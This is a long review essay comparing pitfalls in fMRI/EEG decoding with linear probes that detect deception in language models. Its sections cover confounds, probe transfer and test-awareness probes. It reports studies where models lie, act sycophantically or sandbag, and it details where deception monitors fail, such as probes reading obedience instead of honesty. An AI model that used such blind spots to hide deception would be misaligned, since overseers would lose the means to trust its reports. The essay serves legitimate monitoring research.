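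Of the examples here, this one most closely matches a brain-decoding confound, specifically the extreme case in which the confound coincides exactly with the labels "face" and "house" and no statistical correction can separate them. Both fields then need new trials in which the confound and the label don't coincide. A neuroscientist can usually design such trials, but someone monitoring a deployed model for deception may have no confirmed lies to train on.

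### False statements without deception

A deception probe should not flag a false statement that a model makes without trying to mislead anyone. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes on such statements, using Llama 3.3 70B. One was the probe trained on pairs of instructions. The other was trained on short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie or to tell the truth.

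Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of responses in which the model was sarcastic, played a game called "Wrong Answers Only", or recited a line as an actor. In one such recital, it played a student and repeated a made-up excuse from the prompt. The false alarm rates stayed below 36% when the model spoke as an alien new to Earth, or paraphrased or translated somebody else's lie. When it played a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the role-play probe flagged 96% of responses and the instruction probe flagged 4%.

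Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes respond to role-play, false statements or the topic of deception rather than to an intention to deceive. The results for sarcasm and recital support this well. The lower rates for paraphrase and translation are weaker evidence that the probes can distinguish these tasks from deception, because in the published examples the model adds honest comments, such as an explanation of what it has changed, and averaging over those words would lower the score. Gupta and colleagues also warn that other probes might behave differently.

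The correct label is less clear in harder cases. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares simple deception to a stick insect's camouflage, which fools predators without any intent. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may likewise have learned a reflex. A model told to play a liar may only be following instructions, and some prompts seem to change what a model treats as true, in which case its false answer is sincere. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

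Brain decoding is only a loose parallel. Everyone in the EEG dispute agreed which picture was on the screen, and the dispute was over what the classifier had used to identify it. With deception, researchers can disagree about the label itself, and better controls for layout or wording will not settle that disagreement.

### Truth against obedience

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a role. A sarcastic falsehood would presumably be a lie by that definition, but Gupta's team labels it honest, so no probe could satisfy both definitions. Once researchers have chosen a definition, better training data can still remove many confounds.

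Von Klinski and colleagues asked three models questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set. Each model answered both as a helpful assistant and as a character who denies the facts, in this case a conspiracy theorist. The true answers could be identified from the system prompt alone, so the researchers made a second version of the data in which both true and false answers followed the conspiracy theorist's prompt.

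They also suspected that many probes read whether the model is following instructions. In a test of this, the instruction is to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The response "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. The table shows some of the AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data for the probe | Different system prompts | Same system prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
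|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| A follow-up question, "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt (Cundy and Gleave) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts and their negations, in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus instructions to answer incorrectly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

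With the same system prompt, two of these probes fell below chance. The probes trained on paired replies or on facts and negations barely changed, so they hadn't relied on the system prompt. But all the earlier probes in the table did worse than chance when the correct answer broke an instruction, so a probe of this kind might classify a model as honest because it follows instructions.

Natarajan and colleagues found a possible example. A model playing a Boeing spokesperson had to say whether the company knew about software faults in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because the role called for a lie. A probe trained on instructions about overt lies classified the same answer correctly.

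The probe in the last row of the table comes from von Klinski and colleagues. Its training data include questions that the system prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly, each paired with both a true and a false answer. The true answer is therefore the obedient one in some examples and the disobedient one in others. The probe's perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, since the team designed the data to remove that confound. The 0.976 is more impressive, because the training data contained no conspiracy theorist or medieval physician roles, and the probe scored at least 0.900 in both versions of the role-play test on all three models.

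Other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4, the follow-up question probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and on two others that checked whether it was tracking an answer's likelihood or a character's beliefs, but it scored only 0.171 when the true and false answers shared a system prompt. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood. But it found that the direction separating what people in a past era believed from what they rejected was nearly perpendicular to its truth direction, which is evidence against one simple explanation, that the probe detects whatever sounds plausible to the character.

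Training a separate probe for each type of deception brings smaller gains. On ten datasets, the standard instruction probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689 in Gemma 2 9B. Natarajan and colleagues raised this to 0.797 by picking the best specialised probe for each dataset, but they used the test results to pick it, and this circular selection inflates the figure. A single probe chosen on separate data averaged 0.721. The specialisation is still real. When Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, the probe that did best on one half also did best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

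### When a confounded probe is still useful

Todd and colleagues' distinction between predicting behaviour and identifying what a signal represents applies here too. Cooney and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can help find misbehaviour alongside other tools, even if it responds to something that only tends to accompany lying. The strong hope is that it can support confident claims about what a model believes, which they consider far beyond current methods.

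If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches 73.2% of deceptive responses and flags 1% of the rest would flag 732 deceptive responses and 9,990 others in a million. Only about 7% of its flags would be correct. A flag would therefore be a poor basis for accusing a model of lying, but the probe would still be useful if a person or another model can check the flagged responses, since it cuts the number to read by nearly 99%.

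A deception probe that detects a confound instead is useful only if the confound accompanies deception in the settings where people use the probe. A probe that detects disobedience might catch a model that breaks its instructions in order to mislead a user, but it would probably miss a model that was told to lie.

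## Does a result hold beyond the stimuli or prompts it came from?

An experiment can control for every known confound and still support a narrower claim than it seems to. Researchers show people a few faces and draw conclusions about faces in general, or test a model on a few prompts and draw conclusions about deception in general. Whether the general conclusion is justified depends largely on how many different faces or prompts they used. Measuring each one more times can't make up for having too few.

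### Twenty faces and three shapes

Suppose a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, point out that most researchers would rather report that the region responds more to nouns than to verbs. To support that broader claim, the analysis has to allow for the possibility that other nouns and verbs might have given a different result. In 1973, the psycholinguist Herbert Clark called failing to do this a fallacy.

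The standard fMRI analysis lets people differ in how strongly they respond to a category, but it assumes that everything in the category produces the same response. Westfall and colleagues add a term for the individual stimuli:

*Y* = *β*₀ + (*β*₁ + *p*₁)*X*₁ + (*β*₂ + *p*₂)*X*₂ + Σ *s*ⱼ*x*ⱼ + *e*

*Y* is one person's signal at one moment, *β*₀ is a constant and *e* is noise. *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the expected time courses of responses to nouns and verbs, *β*₁ and *β*₂ are the average strengths of those responses, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are this person's departures from the averages. In the new term, *x*ⱼ is the expected time course for stimulus *j*, and *s*ⱼ is how much more or less strongly people respond to it than to the average stimulus in its category. "Desk" might have a high *s* and "spoon" a low one. Statisticians call this a mixed model because it combines fixed effects (the *β*s) with random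 effects (the *p*s and *s*s), which it treats as samples from a larger population.

The simplest case shows why the term matters. If *n* people all respond to the same *m* stimuli, the variance of the average response is

*P*/*n* + *S*/*m* + *E*/(*nm*)

where *P* is the variance between people, *S* the variance between stimuli and *E* the remaining noise. Testing more people shrinks *P*/*n* and *E*/(*nm*) but does nothing to *S*/*m*. The standard analysis omits nearly all of *S*/*m*, so it is most overconfident when a study has many people and few stimuli.

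Westfall and colleagues reanalysed scans of 111 people who had looked at 20 angry or fearful faces and three geometric shapes. In the standard analysis, the amygdala responded more strongly to faces than to shapes (*z* = 26) and to angry faces than to fearful ones (*z* = 3.3). Adding the stimulus term reduced these values to 2.8 and 0.7. It also reduced the number of brain regions, out of 100, that distinguished faces from shapes at a threshold of *z* = 3 from 59 to 2, and the number that distinguished angry from fearful faces from 27 to 0.

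The fusiform face area, where *z* had been 31, was one of the regions that no longer passed. Many experiments with other faces have found a strong response there, so the new result gives little reason to doubt that the response is real. The response varies greatly from face to face, and this set of stimuli is too small to establish a general difference. The correction may also be somewhat too harsh, because everyone saw the stimuli in the same order and the model can't separate the effect of a face from that of its position.

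Of 100 randomly chosen fMRI experiments, 63 used a sample of stimuli in a way that required the extra term. In simulations, leaving it out raised the false-positive rate from the intended 5% to as much as 65%. Using more stimuli greatly reduces the problem. In another dataset, people solved arithmetic problems drawn from a pool of more than 7,000, and nearly all of them heard the same six stories. Adding the stimulus term lowered the average *z* by 4% for arithmetic and by 45% for stories.

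### Eight prompts, sampled 100 times each

Suppose a researcher writes eight prompts that tempt a language model to lie, samples 100 answers to each, and reports the average score that a deception probe gives them. The study has 800 answers, but answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. Let *ρ* be the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between prompts. The 800 answers are then worth as much as

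800 / (1 + 99*ρ*)

independent ones.

| Share of variance due to the prompt (*ρ*) | Effective sample |
|---|---|
| 0 | 800 |
| 0.1 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 |

With eight prompts and a correlation *ρ* of 0.5 between the scores of answers to the same prompt, sampling 1,000 answers per prompt instead of 100 leaves the effective sample at about 16. Using 16 prompts with 50 answers each raises it to 31 with the same total of 800 answers. If the probe uses activations from the end of the prompt, before the answer begins, *ρ* is exactly 1, because those activations are identical for every answer to that prompt. A simple and safe analysis is to average the scores for each prompt and treat the averages as the data.

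Treating the effective sample size as eight still assumes that the prompts fairly represent the situations the researcher wants to write about. Eight prompts about insider trading support, at most, a claim about insider trading. Cross-validation doesn't solve this if the same prompts appear in both training and testing, because a probe can learn to recognise eight prompts without learning anything about lies.

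### Neighbouring sentences

Test data can also overlap with training data even when no stimulus repeats, as the drift in the EEG recordings showed. Continuous speech or text links the two sets further, because neighbouring sentences usually share a topic.

This has affected research on whether language models resemble the brain. Researchers give a model the same text that people read or heard while their brain activity was recorded, then train an encoder to predict that activity from the model's activations. They call the encoder's accuracy on held-out data a brain score. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three datasets. GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, did best, and models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher scores. The team took this as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language.

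The data had been split into training and test sets by shuffling. In one dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences, and the shuffle put some sentences from a passage in the training set and others in the test set. Neighbouring scans are similar, and so are GPT2-XL's activations for neighbouring sentences, because the model processes each sentence in the context of those before it. An encoder can therefore predict a test scan fairly well just by matching its sentence to the passage it came from.

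Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, tested a model that contained no language. It represented sentences with numbers that were similar for nearby sentences within a passage and unrelated between passages. With shuffled splits, it beat GPT2-XL in both of the dataset's experiments and accounted for 81.5% and 62.7% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. On scans of people listening to stories, it explained over 100 times as much variance as GPT2-XL.

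When whole passages are held out, the wordless model scores zero by design. GPT2-XL still predicted some activity in the passage data, but its middle layers now did best, whereas its early and late layers had done best with shuffled splits. Three simple features (a sentence's length, its position in the passage and the meanings of its separate words) accounted for 81% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 90% in the other.

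In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to 44 models. Without shuffling, they found no significant link between next-word prediction and brain scores among the models that use context. They also examined an untrained GPT2-XL, because Schrimpf's team had suggested that the high scores of untrained models might mean that the transformer's design is itself brain-like. Position and the rate at which words arrived accounted for more than 98% of what this model could predict.

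These findings apply to three datasets with five to ten participants each. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other data and found shuffled splits in one. In *Open reviews* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase agreed with their criticism of shuffling but worried that readers would use it to dismiss the whole field. Larger studies, including one with fMRI scans of 100 people, have found the link with next-word prediction. Nastase also described stricter tests than holding out a continuous stretch, such as testing on a new story, words absent from training, or new people.

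The same kind of leak can inflate a probe's accuracy if researchers train it on individual tokens, since tokens from one answer share most of their context. Keeping each text entirely in the training set or the test set prevents this. Keeping all texts built from the same template in the same set is safer.

### One concept in 36 wrappers

A probe's training prompts are also a sample, though researchers rarely treat them as one. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined probes for test awareness. Each probe's direction was the model's average activation on prompts announcing an evaluation minus its average on prompts suggesting ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind and combined them in all 36 ways around identical task text, so that each pair of framings, or wrapper, gave one direction. Noël then computed each direction's AUROC on 400 other prompts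 and scored the direction by the largest distance from 0.5 at any layer.

Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether such scores rise or fall as models get larger. Noël found both trends in the same four Qwen2.5 models, which have 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, depending on the wrapper. The correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 and was positive for 21 wrappers and negative for 15. Extreme correlations are easy to get with only four models, but these were not just noise in the test prompts, because each wrapper gave a similar trend on separate halves of the prompts.

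Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. A much larger part came from the models ranking differently under different wrappers. The reliability of a comparison between models is

*M* / (*M* + *W*/*k* + *I*/*n* + *R*/(*kn*))

for *k* wrappers and *n* sets of test prompts. *M* is the variance between models, *W* the variance that arises because wrappers affect models differently, *I* the equivalent for test prompts, and *R* the rest. As with the faces, collecting more of one thing can't compensate for too little of another. With one wrapper the reliability was 0.018, and an unlimited supply of test prompts would raise it only to 0.021. Unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.541, still short of the conventional standard of 0.80. About nine wrappers would reach that standard if the models really differed as much as published scores suggest.

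The low figure could arise even with good probes, because the four models are similar and may differ very little in test awareness. Any instrument has low reliability when the things it compares are nearly the same. Reliability varied from 0.012 to 0.263 across this family and two others. One of the earlier findings, a rise with size across 15 models, also held up after the only correction Noël could apply to it. The results still give good reason not to compare models using only one wrapper.

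The directions also differed between wrappers. Noël measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was 0.9995 for directions from the same wrapper with different task texts, and 0.37 for directions from different wrappers. Two probes with a similarity this low may still classify prompts the same way, because ordinary cosine similarity gives dimensions in which the activations barely vary as much weight as the others.

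### Training on one kind of lie and testing on another

Cross-decoding means training a decoder on one set of stimuli and testing it on another that differs in a chosen way. Kamitani and Tong, for example, trained on single gratings and tested on overlapping ones. If the decoder succeeds, some signal distinguishes the labels in the same way in both sets, which rules out explanations that depend on what changed between them. A confound that both sets share can still explain the success.

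In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a model's lies in English detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.0, even when the prompts had matching lengths. The probe can't have relied on English words. But the study elicits lies through role-play or a game of bluff, so the probe may be detecting the instruction to deceive instead of the lie, and such a probe should also transfer between languages.

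Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a wider range of changes in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of true and false statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. Nearly all of them failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They did equally badly when the prompt asked the model to be dishonest and the researchers labelled true statements as lies. This second failure is weak evidence against a truth probe, because the labels contradict the truth.

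When a probe fails to transfer to another dataset, the model may still have a common representation of truth, because the probe may have learned a direction specific to its training set when a more general one was available. Ying and colleagues support this by training one probe on all the datasets together. It did about as well on each dataset as a probe trained on that dataset alone.

However, the joint probe could succeed without finding anything the datasets have in common. If one direction marks false facts and an unrelated direction marks flattery, a probe can add the two and detect both. This can't explain the transfer between the five kinds of statement, where each probe was trained on only one kind, but it might explain the joint probe's success on sycophancy. A harder test would be to leave one dataset out of the joint training and test the probe on it.

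Ying and colleagues could account for nearly all the variation in transfer (*R*² = 0.98) with a different measure of similarity between two probes:

similarity = *w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B / √(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A × *w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B)

Here *w*_A and *w*_B are the probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. Ordinary cosine similarity had an *R*² of 0.56. The new measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of the probes was trained on that kind of data and is nearly always right, so it is not very surprising that the other probe's agreement with it predicts the other probe's success. The measure also requires labels from the new setting, so researchers can't use it to predict that a probe will fail where they have no labels.

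Transfer can also change when developers train a model further. Probes trained on factual, logical, fictional and definitional statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

### When a probe does worse than chance

Some probes do much worse than chance on a new kind of lie. Liars' Bench is a collection of lies that four models produced. In one of its datasets, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it knows. *Beyond Liars' Bench* reports that an ordinary linear probe trained on other lies had an AUROC of 0.14 at one layer and 0.13 at another on this dataset. The paper concludes that the model represents a plain fabrication and a false denial of knowledge in opposite ways.

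A simpler possibility is that the probe scores denials of knowledge as honest. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, found that 125 of the 139 lies in Llama 3.3 70B's version of this dataset were denials, while most of the honest answers were not. Checking whether a reply denied knowledge, without reading any activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916. Such a probe will therefore fall far below chance, whatever the model represents about lying. Results also depend on the layer. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40, though even at layer 40 it caught none of the lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers.

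### Improving transfer

Al Zami and colleagues trained ordinary probes on one dataset at a time. In Llama, these probes averaged 0.983 on their own dataset and 0.732 on the others. The researchers also had the model play deceptive and honest characters, and subtracted the average activations of one group from those of the other. This persona direction averaged 0.916 across the datasets without using any of them for training. It also beat the ordinary probes in Mistral and Gemma, but in Qwen it scored 0.453, compared with 0.559 for the probes.

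Much of the persona direction's advantage in Llama came from the dataset of denials. Without that dataset, a probe trained on all the datasets except the one being tested did about as well (0.915, against 0.917 for the persona direction). Testing on a dataset left out of training is harder than the test used for Ying's joint probe, and the result suggests that much of the transfer problem comes from training on only one kind of lie.

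Al Zami and colleagues tested whether the persona direction detected lies or just the wording of a denial by selecting replies that consisted only of "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were true. The persona direction scored 0.721, below the top of the usual range for random directions, 0.733. A direction built from questions the model could or couldn't answer, all followed by the same denial, scored 0.793. This second direction scored clearly above the random range in Mistral, slightly above it in Qwen and not above it in Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test.

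*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) tested an earlier version of the persona method in smaller models and found that probes transferred better when they used only the main ways in which activations differ between characters. When Al Zami and colleagues tried such a probe in Llama 70B, it averaged 0.639, worse than an ordinary probe.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also restrict what a probe can use. They trained on role-play in Llama 3.1 8B and divided the activations into principal components, the directions along which the training data vary most. A language model then read the examples at both ends of each component and judged whether the contrast between them would apply elsewhere. Training only on the 19 components it rated most promising raised the AUROC on reports of insider trading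 from 0.706 to 0.881, but on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, the increase was only from 0.606 to 0.662. Choosing the components using labelled examples from the new setting gave scores of 0.929 and 0.832. So the role-play data contained components that would have transferred better, but the judge couldn't reliably identify them. The study covers only one model and one training set.

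### Why cheap prompts don't settle the matter

Researchers who work on language models can produce new stimuli far more easily than neuroscientists can. A program can run tens of thousands of prompts through a model without tiring out a human participant, so the number of stimuli is rarely the obstacle.

Variety is harder to achieve. Researchers often ask a language model to write the prompts, and it tends to write the two classes in recognisably different ways. Al Zami and colleagues had Claude Opus write 60 questions with well-known answers and 60 that nobody could answer. A text classifier told the two sets apart 95% of the time, and 86% of the time when a second attempt used matched pairs. In Noël's 400 test prompts, which came from an existing benchmark, the words alone distinguished tests from ordinary use with an AUROC of 0.993. A thousand more prompts from the same source would probably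 have the same flaw.

Deliberately varying the questions doesn't always help either. The persona direction relied on 30 questions about workplace advice. Adding 30 more of the same type gave an average AUROC of 0.904 across five datasets, while adding 30 with varied topics and formats typically gave 0.890. Nobody has a list of all the situations in which a model might lie, so researchers have to guess which kinds of variety matter.

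Lies also take more work to collect than prompts. To build their sycophancy dataset, Ying and colleagues first asked the model each question without pressure, then asked it again in a prompt where the user claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They kept the cases where the model changed its answer to agree and paired them with cases where it didn't. A researcher can generate thousands of such questions in an afternoon, but the number of usable lies depends on how often the model changes its answer to agree with the user.

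## Does decodable information mean information the system uses?

A probe can avoid every known confound, work on every new dataset, and still detect something that has no effect on the model's answers. Brain decoders have the same problem, because they don't test whether the rest of the brain uses the information they detect. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, count a pattern of activity as representing something only if its function is to pass that information to other regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour.

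Suppose that seeing a face rather than a house changes a region's activity by the vector *a*, and that the next region computes a weighted sum of that activity with weights *u*. The next region's output then changes by

*u* · *a* = *u*₁*a*₁ + *u*₂*a*₂ + …

If *a* is (1, 0) and *u* is (0, 1), a decoder can identify faces from the first channel, but the next region draws only on the second, so faces don't change its output. Decodability depends on how large *a* is compared with the noise, while use also depends on *u*, which a brain scan doesn't record. In a language model, researchers know every weight, but the later layers are nonlinear and interact, so researchers usually test whether the model uses something by changing it and observing the effect.

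### Decoding from the retina

The retina responds differently to different photographs, so a sufficiently powerful decoder could tell cats from dogs using its activity alone. Nobody concludes that the retina recognises animals. A theorem called the data processing inequality makes the point general. If the animal *Y* affects an early stage *X*₁, and *X*₁ is the only thing that passes information about *Y* on to a later stage *X*₂, then

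*I*(*Y*; *X*₂) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*₁)

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. So if a decoder can read something from the later stage, some decoder could in principle read it from the earlier one. Ivanova and colleagues note that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina".

The theorem applies to a chain, in which each stage receives information only from the one before it, and the cortex isn't organized that way. According to Kriegeskorte and Douglas, about a third of all possible connections between visual areas exist in primates, and many of them skip stages or run backwards. The primary visual cortex (V1) can therefore carry information that never passed through the retina, such as what a person is attending to or remembering. A transformer's layers do form a chain if all token positions are taken together.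 At a single position, however, information can increase with depth, because attention copies it from earlier in the text. For example, a probe on the last word of a sentence may find a person's name at layer 10 that was absent from that position at layer 2.

Researchers usually respond to the retina problem by using only linear decoders, which are sensitive to the format of the information as well as its presence. Suppose two units are each on or off at random, and a feature is present when exactly one of them is on. The units determine the feature completely, but no linear decoder can classify more than three of the four combinations correctly. If a later layer has a unit that is on exactly when the feature is present, a linear decoder on that layer will score 100%. The later layer contains no additional information, but the feature is now in a form that a single neuron could read, which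 neuroscientists call explicit.

Even a linear decoder would distinguish a cat from a dog using retinal activity if researchers trained and tested it on the same two photographs. Adding photographs doesn't solve this by itself, because the decoder has a weight for every channel and can fit a large set of particular images. Kriegeskorte and Douglas therefore require testing the decoder on cats and dogs that weren't in the training set, a test that a linear decoder on the retina should fail.

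### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue in *Decoding the Brain* that linear decoders don't solve the problem either. They criticize what they call the decoder's dictum, which holds that being able to decode information from patterns of neural activity is strong evidence that the patterns represent it. The reasoning behind the dictum is that if a region represents something, other regions must be able to decode it, and neurons probably do so by adding up their inputs. On this view, a linear decoder can stand in for the brain's own decoding because it also adds up its inputs.

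Ritchie and colleagues accept that the two kinds of calculation are similar, but they call linear decoders "informationally greedy". Such a decoder will use any difference between conditions that a weighted sum can pick up, and it need not use the same signal or weights as the brain. Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can't Do*, likewise warns that classifiers respond to activity outside the process under study.

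Decoding accuracy can be a poor guide to which brain region is more specialised for a feature, as research on visual motion shows. Most cells in the area V5/MT+ respond to a particular direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Yet when Seymour and colleagues decoded motion from fMRI in 2009, they reached 86% accuracy in V1 and only 65% in V5/MT+. A later study found a direction-related bias in the signal from V1 and its neighbours but not from V5/MT+, which appears to explain the difference.

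Low decoding accuracy can mislead too. Dubois and colleagues compared fMRI with recordings from single neurons in the parts of the macaque brain that respond to faces. In the frontmost of these, the neurons strongly distinguished one individual's face from another's, but the fMRI decoder could not tell them apart.

Ritchie and colleagues anticipate the reply that no working scientist believes the dictum, and list papers that state or imply it. Some of their quotations are weak evidence. For instance, Kamitani and Tong only suggested that their approach could help study the neural basis of other mental content. But Kriegeskorte and Kievit wrote in 2013 that a property is "explicitly represented" if it can be read out with a linear combination of neurons' activities, which is very close to the dictum.

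The examples show that decoding can mislead, but not how often. V1 does represent orientation, and decoders find it there. Ritchie and colleagues allow that decoding can support a claim about representation when other evidence agrees, so their conclusion is less sweeping than their statement that the dictum is false.

Others question whether decoding can identify which information is present. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, imagine a neuroscientist who decodes whether people are looking at living or non-living things, using pictures in which all the living things happen to be small and all the non-living things large. The two labels coincide, like truth and the prescribed answer in Jayabahu's ally trials, so a decoder for size does exactly as well on the same data. Pictures of large living things and small non-living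 things would separate size from life, but Gessell and colleagues object that another category might still coincide with the labels. They are right, but the same objection applies to any conclusion from a finite experiment.

The brain may also use a different format from the one researchers assume. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decodes the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. The decoding works because each decimal number corresponds to one binary number, even though the two systems use different digits and rules.

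### Linking patterns to behaviour

If the brain uses a pattern, the pattern should be weaker when people make mistakes. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher tested this in 2007 by scanning people while they judged shapes. As Ritchie and colleagues describe the study, the shape's category could be decoded from early visual areas equally well whether people answered correctly or not. It could be decoded from the lateral occipital cortex, a later visual region that responds to objects, only on trials that people got right.

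So the early areas can contain the right answer on a trial where the person gives the wrong one. The study provides weaker evidence that the brain reads the answer from the lateral occipital cortex, because a lapse of attention might blur the pattern there and separately cause the mistake. Ritchie and colleagues also point out that a region may carry information that correlates with what the brain uses, even if the brain doesn't read from that region. For example, V1 activity can predict whether someone sees a visual illusion, perhaps because early processing affects the later stages that determine the answer.

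They suggest testing a more specific prediction, based on a psychological model of how people decide. One such model treats a decision as a comparison between some evidence and a boundary, with faster responses when the evidence lies further from the boundary. The corresponding distance for a linear decoder is

distance = |*w* · *x* + *b*| / |*w*|

where *x* is the pattern of activity and *w* and *b* are the decoder's weights and constant. In two studies, people responded faster to pictures whose patterns lay further from the boundary. Ritchie and colleagues think that such results make it implausible that the information is in a format the brain can't use. But a clear photograph of a cat might produce both a distinctive pattern in an area the brain ignores and a quick answer. They don't claim that these studies settle the matter, and a correlation probably can't.

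### Prediction and explanation

Whether this matters depends on the decoder's purpose. Hebart and Baker (2017), in *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function*, distinguish decoding for prediction from decoding for interpretation, and illustrate the difference with a 2006 competition in which teams used fMRI data to predict how people had rated the objects, places, sounds and emotions in segments of films. The winners were data scientists who admitted they had known little about the brain. Many of the voxels their classifier relied on lay in the ventricles, which are fluid-filled cavities, and in other places where the signal mostly reflects physiological noise. Hebart and Baker suspect the classifier exploited head movement and changes in that noise.

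This was acceptable as prediction, because a predictive decoder needs high accuracy in the setting where people will use it and can use any information that will also be available there. The organisers had also hoped to learn how the brain represents experience, but the winning entry was of little use for that. The next year they added a separate prize for neuroscience.

An interpretive decoder can be much less accurate than one built for practical use. If decoding from a brain region reliably reaches 55% accuracy where chance is 50%, the region carries some information about the stimulus, although 55% would be useless in a device that helps a paralysed person communicate. But the researcher has to exclude other sources of information, such as head movement, even if people always move their heads in the same way when they see the stimulus.

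The two aims are just as easy to confuse in language models. A deception probe can be useful for flagging responses whether or not the model uses the information the probe detects, but a researcher who claims that the model relies on a representation of honesty needs a different kind of evidence. Gupta and colleagues find that researchers studying misaligned models sometimes treat a correlation with an internal state as evidence of a cause, and they call for the same distinction there.

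### A large weight on an empty channel

Researchers often look inside a successful decoder to see which channels it relied on. This seems a natural way to find where the brain or the model keeps the information, but Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show that it can give the wrong answer. In their simplest example, channel 1 records the signal of interest *s* plus interference *d*, such as a heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat:

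*x*₁ = *s* + *d*
*x*₂ = *d*

Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The weights are equal in size, even though channel 2 contains none of the signal and the decoder uses it only to cancel the heartbeat.

To find out where the signal is, one can multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. Say the signal has a variance of 1, the heartbeat has a variance of 4, and the two are independent. Channel 1 then has a variance of 5, channel 2 has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. The multiplication gives

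(5 × 1 + 4 × (−1), 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) = (1, 0)

This result is the activation pattern, and it correctly places the signal in channel 1 alone. In general,

*a* = Σ*w* / (*w*ᵀΣ*w*)

where Σ is the covariance matrix and *w* holds the weights. The formula works because Σ*w* is the covariance of each channel with the decoder's output. Channel 2 doesn't vary with the output *s*, so its entry is zero.

A channel that does not differ between the classes can even get the larger weight. In another of Haufe's examples, two classes differ only in channel 1, but the noise in the two channels is correlated so that the best weights are proportional to (1, 2). The correlation with the label is 0.83 for channel 1 alone, 0.04 for channel 2 alone, and 0.92 for the weighted combination. The activation pattern is again proportional to (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on the weights to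 decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

Informative channels can also receive small weights. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that when two voxels carry nearly the same information, the fitting procedure may give weight to one and little or none to the other. If the noise is independent and equally strong in every channel, the best weights and the pattern point in the same direction, but neighbouring voxels and a language model's activations rarely meet that condition. Confounds also affect the pattern. If the decoder relies on head movement, the pattern will show where head movement affects the scan.

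### Which direction to steer with

The difference between weights and patterns matters in practice when researchers steer a language model, which means adding a vector *v* to its activations while it runs:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *α* sets the strength. A researcher who wants a more honest model could take *v* from the weights of an honesty probe, or compute it by subtracting the average activation on dishonest examples from the average on honest ones. In the two-channel example, adding the weights would raise channel 1 and lower channel 2, although the signal never affects channel 2. Adding the pattern (1, 0) reproduces the change that the signal makes. But the weights raise the decoder's output by 2 and the pattern raises it by only 1, so a researcher who judged the steering by the probe's score would choose the weights.

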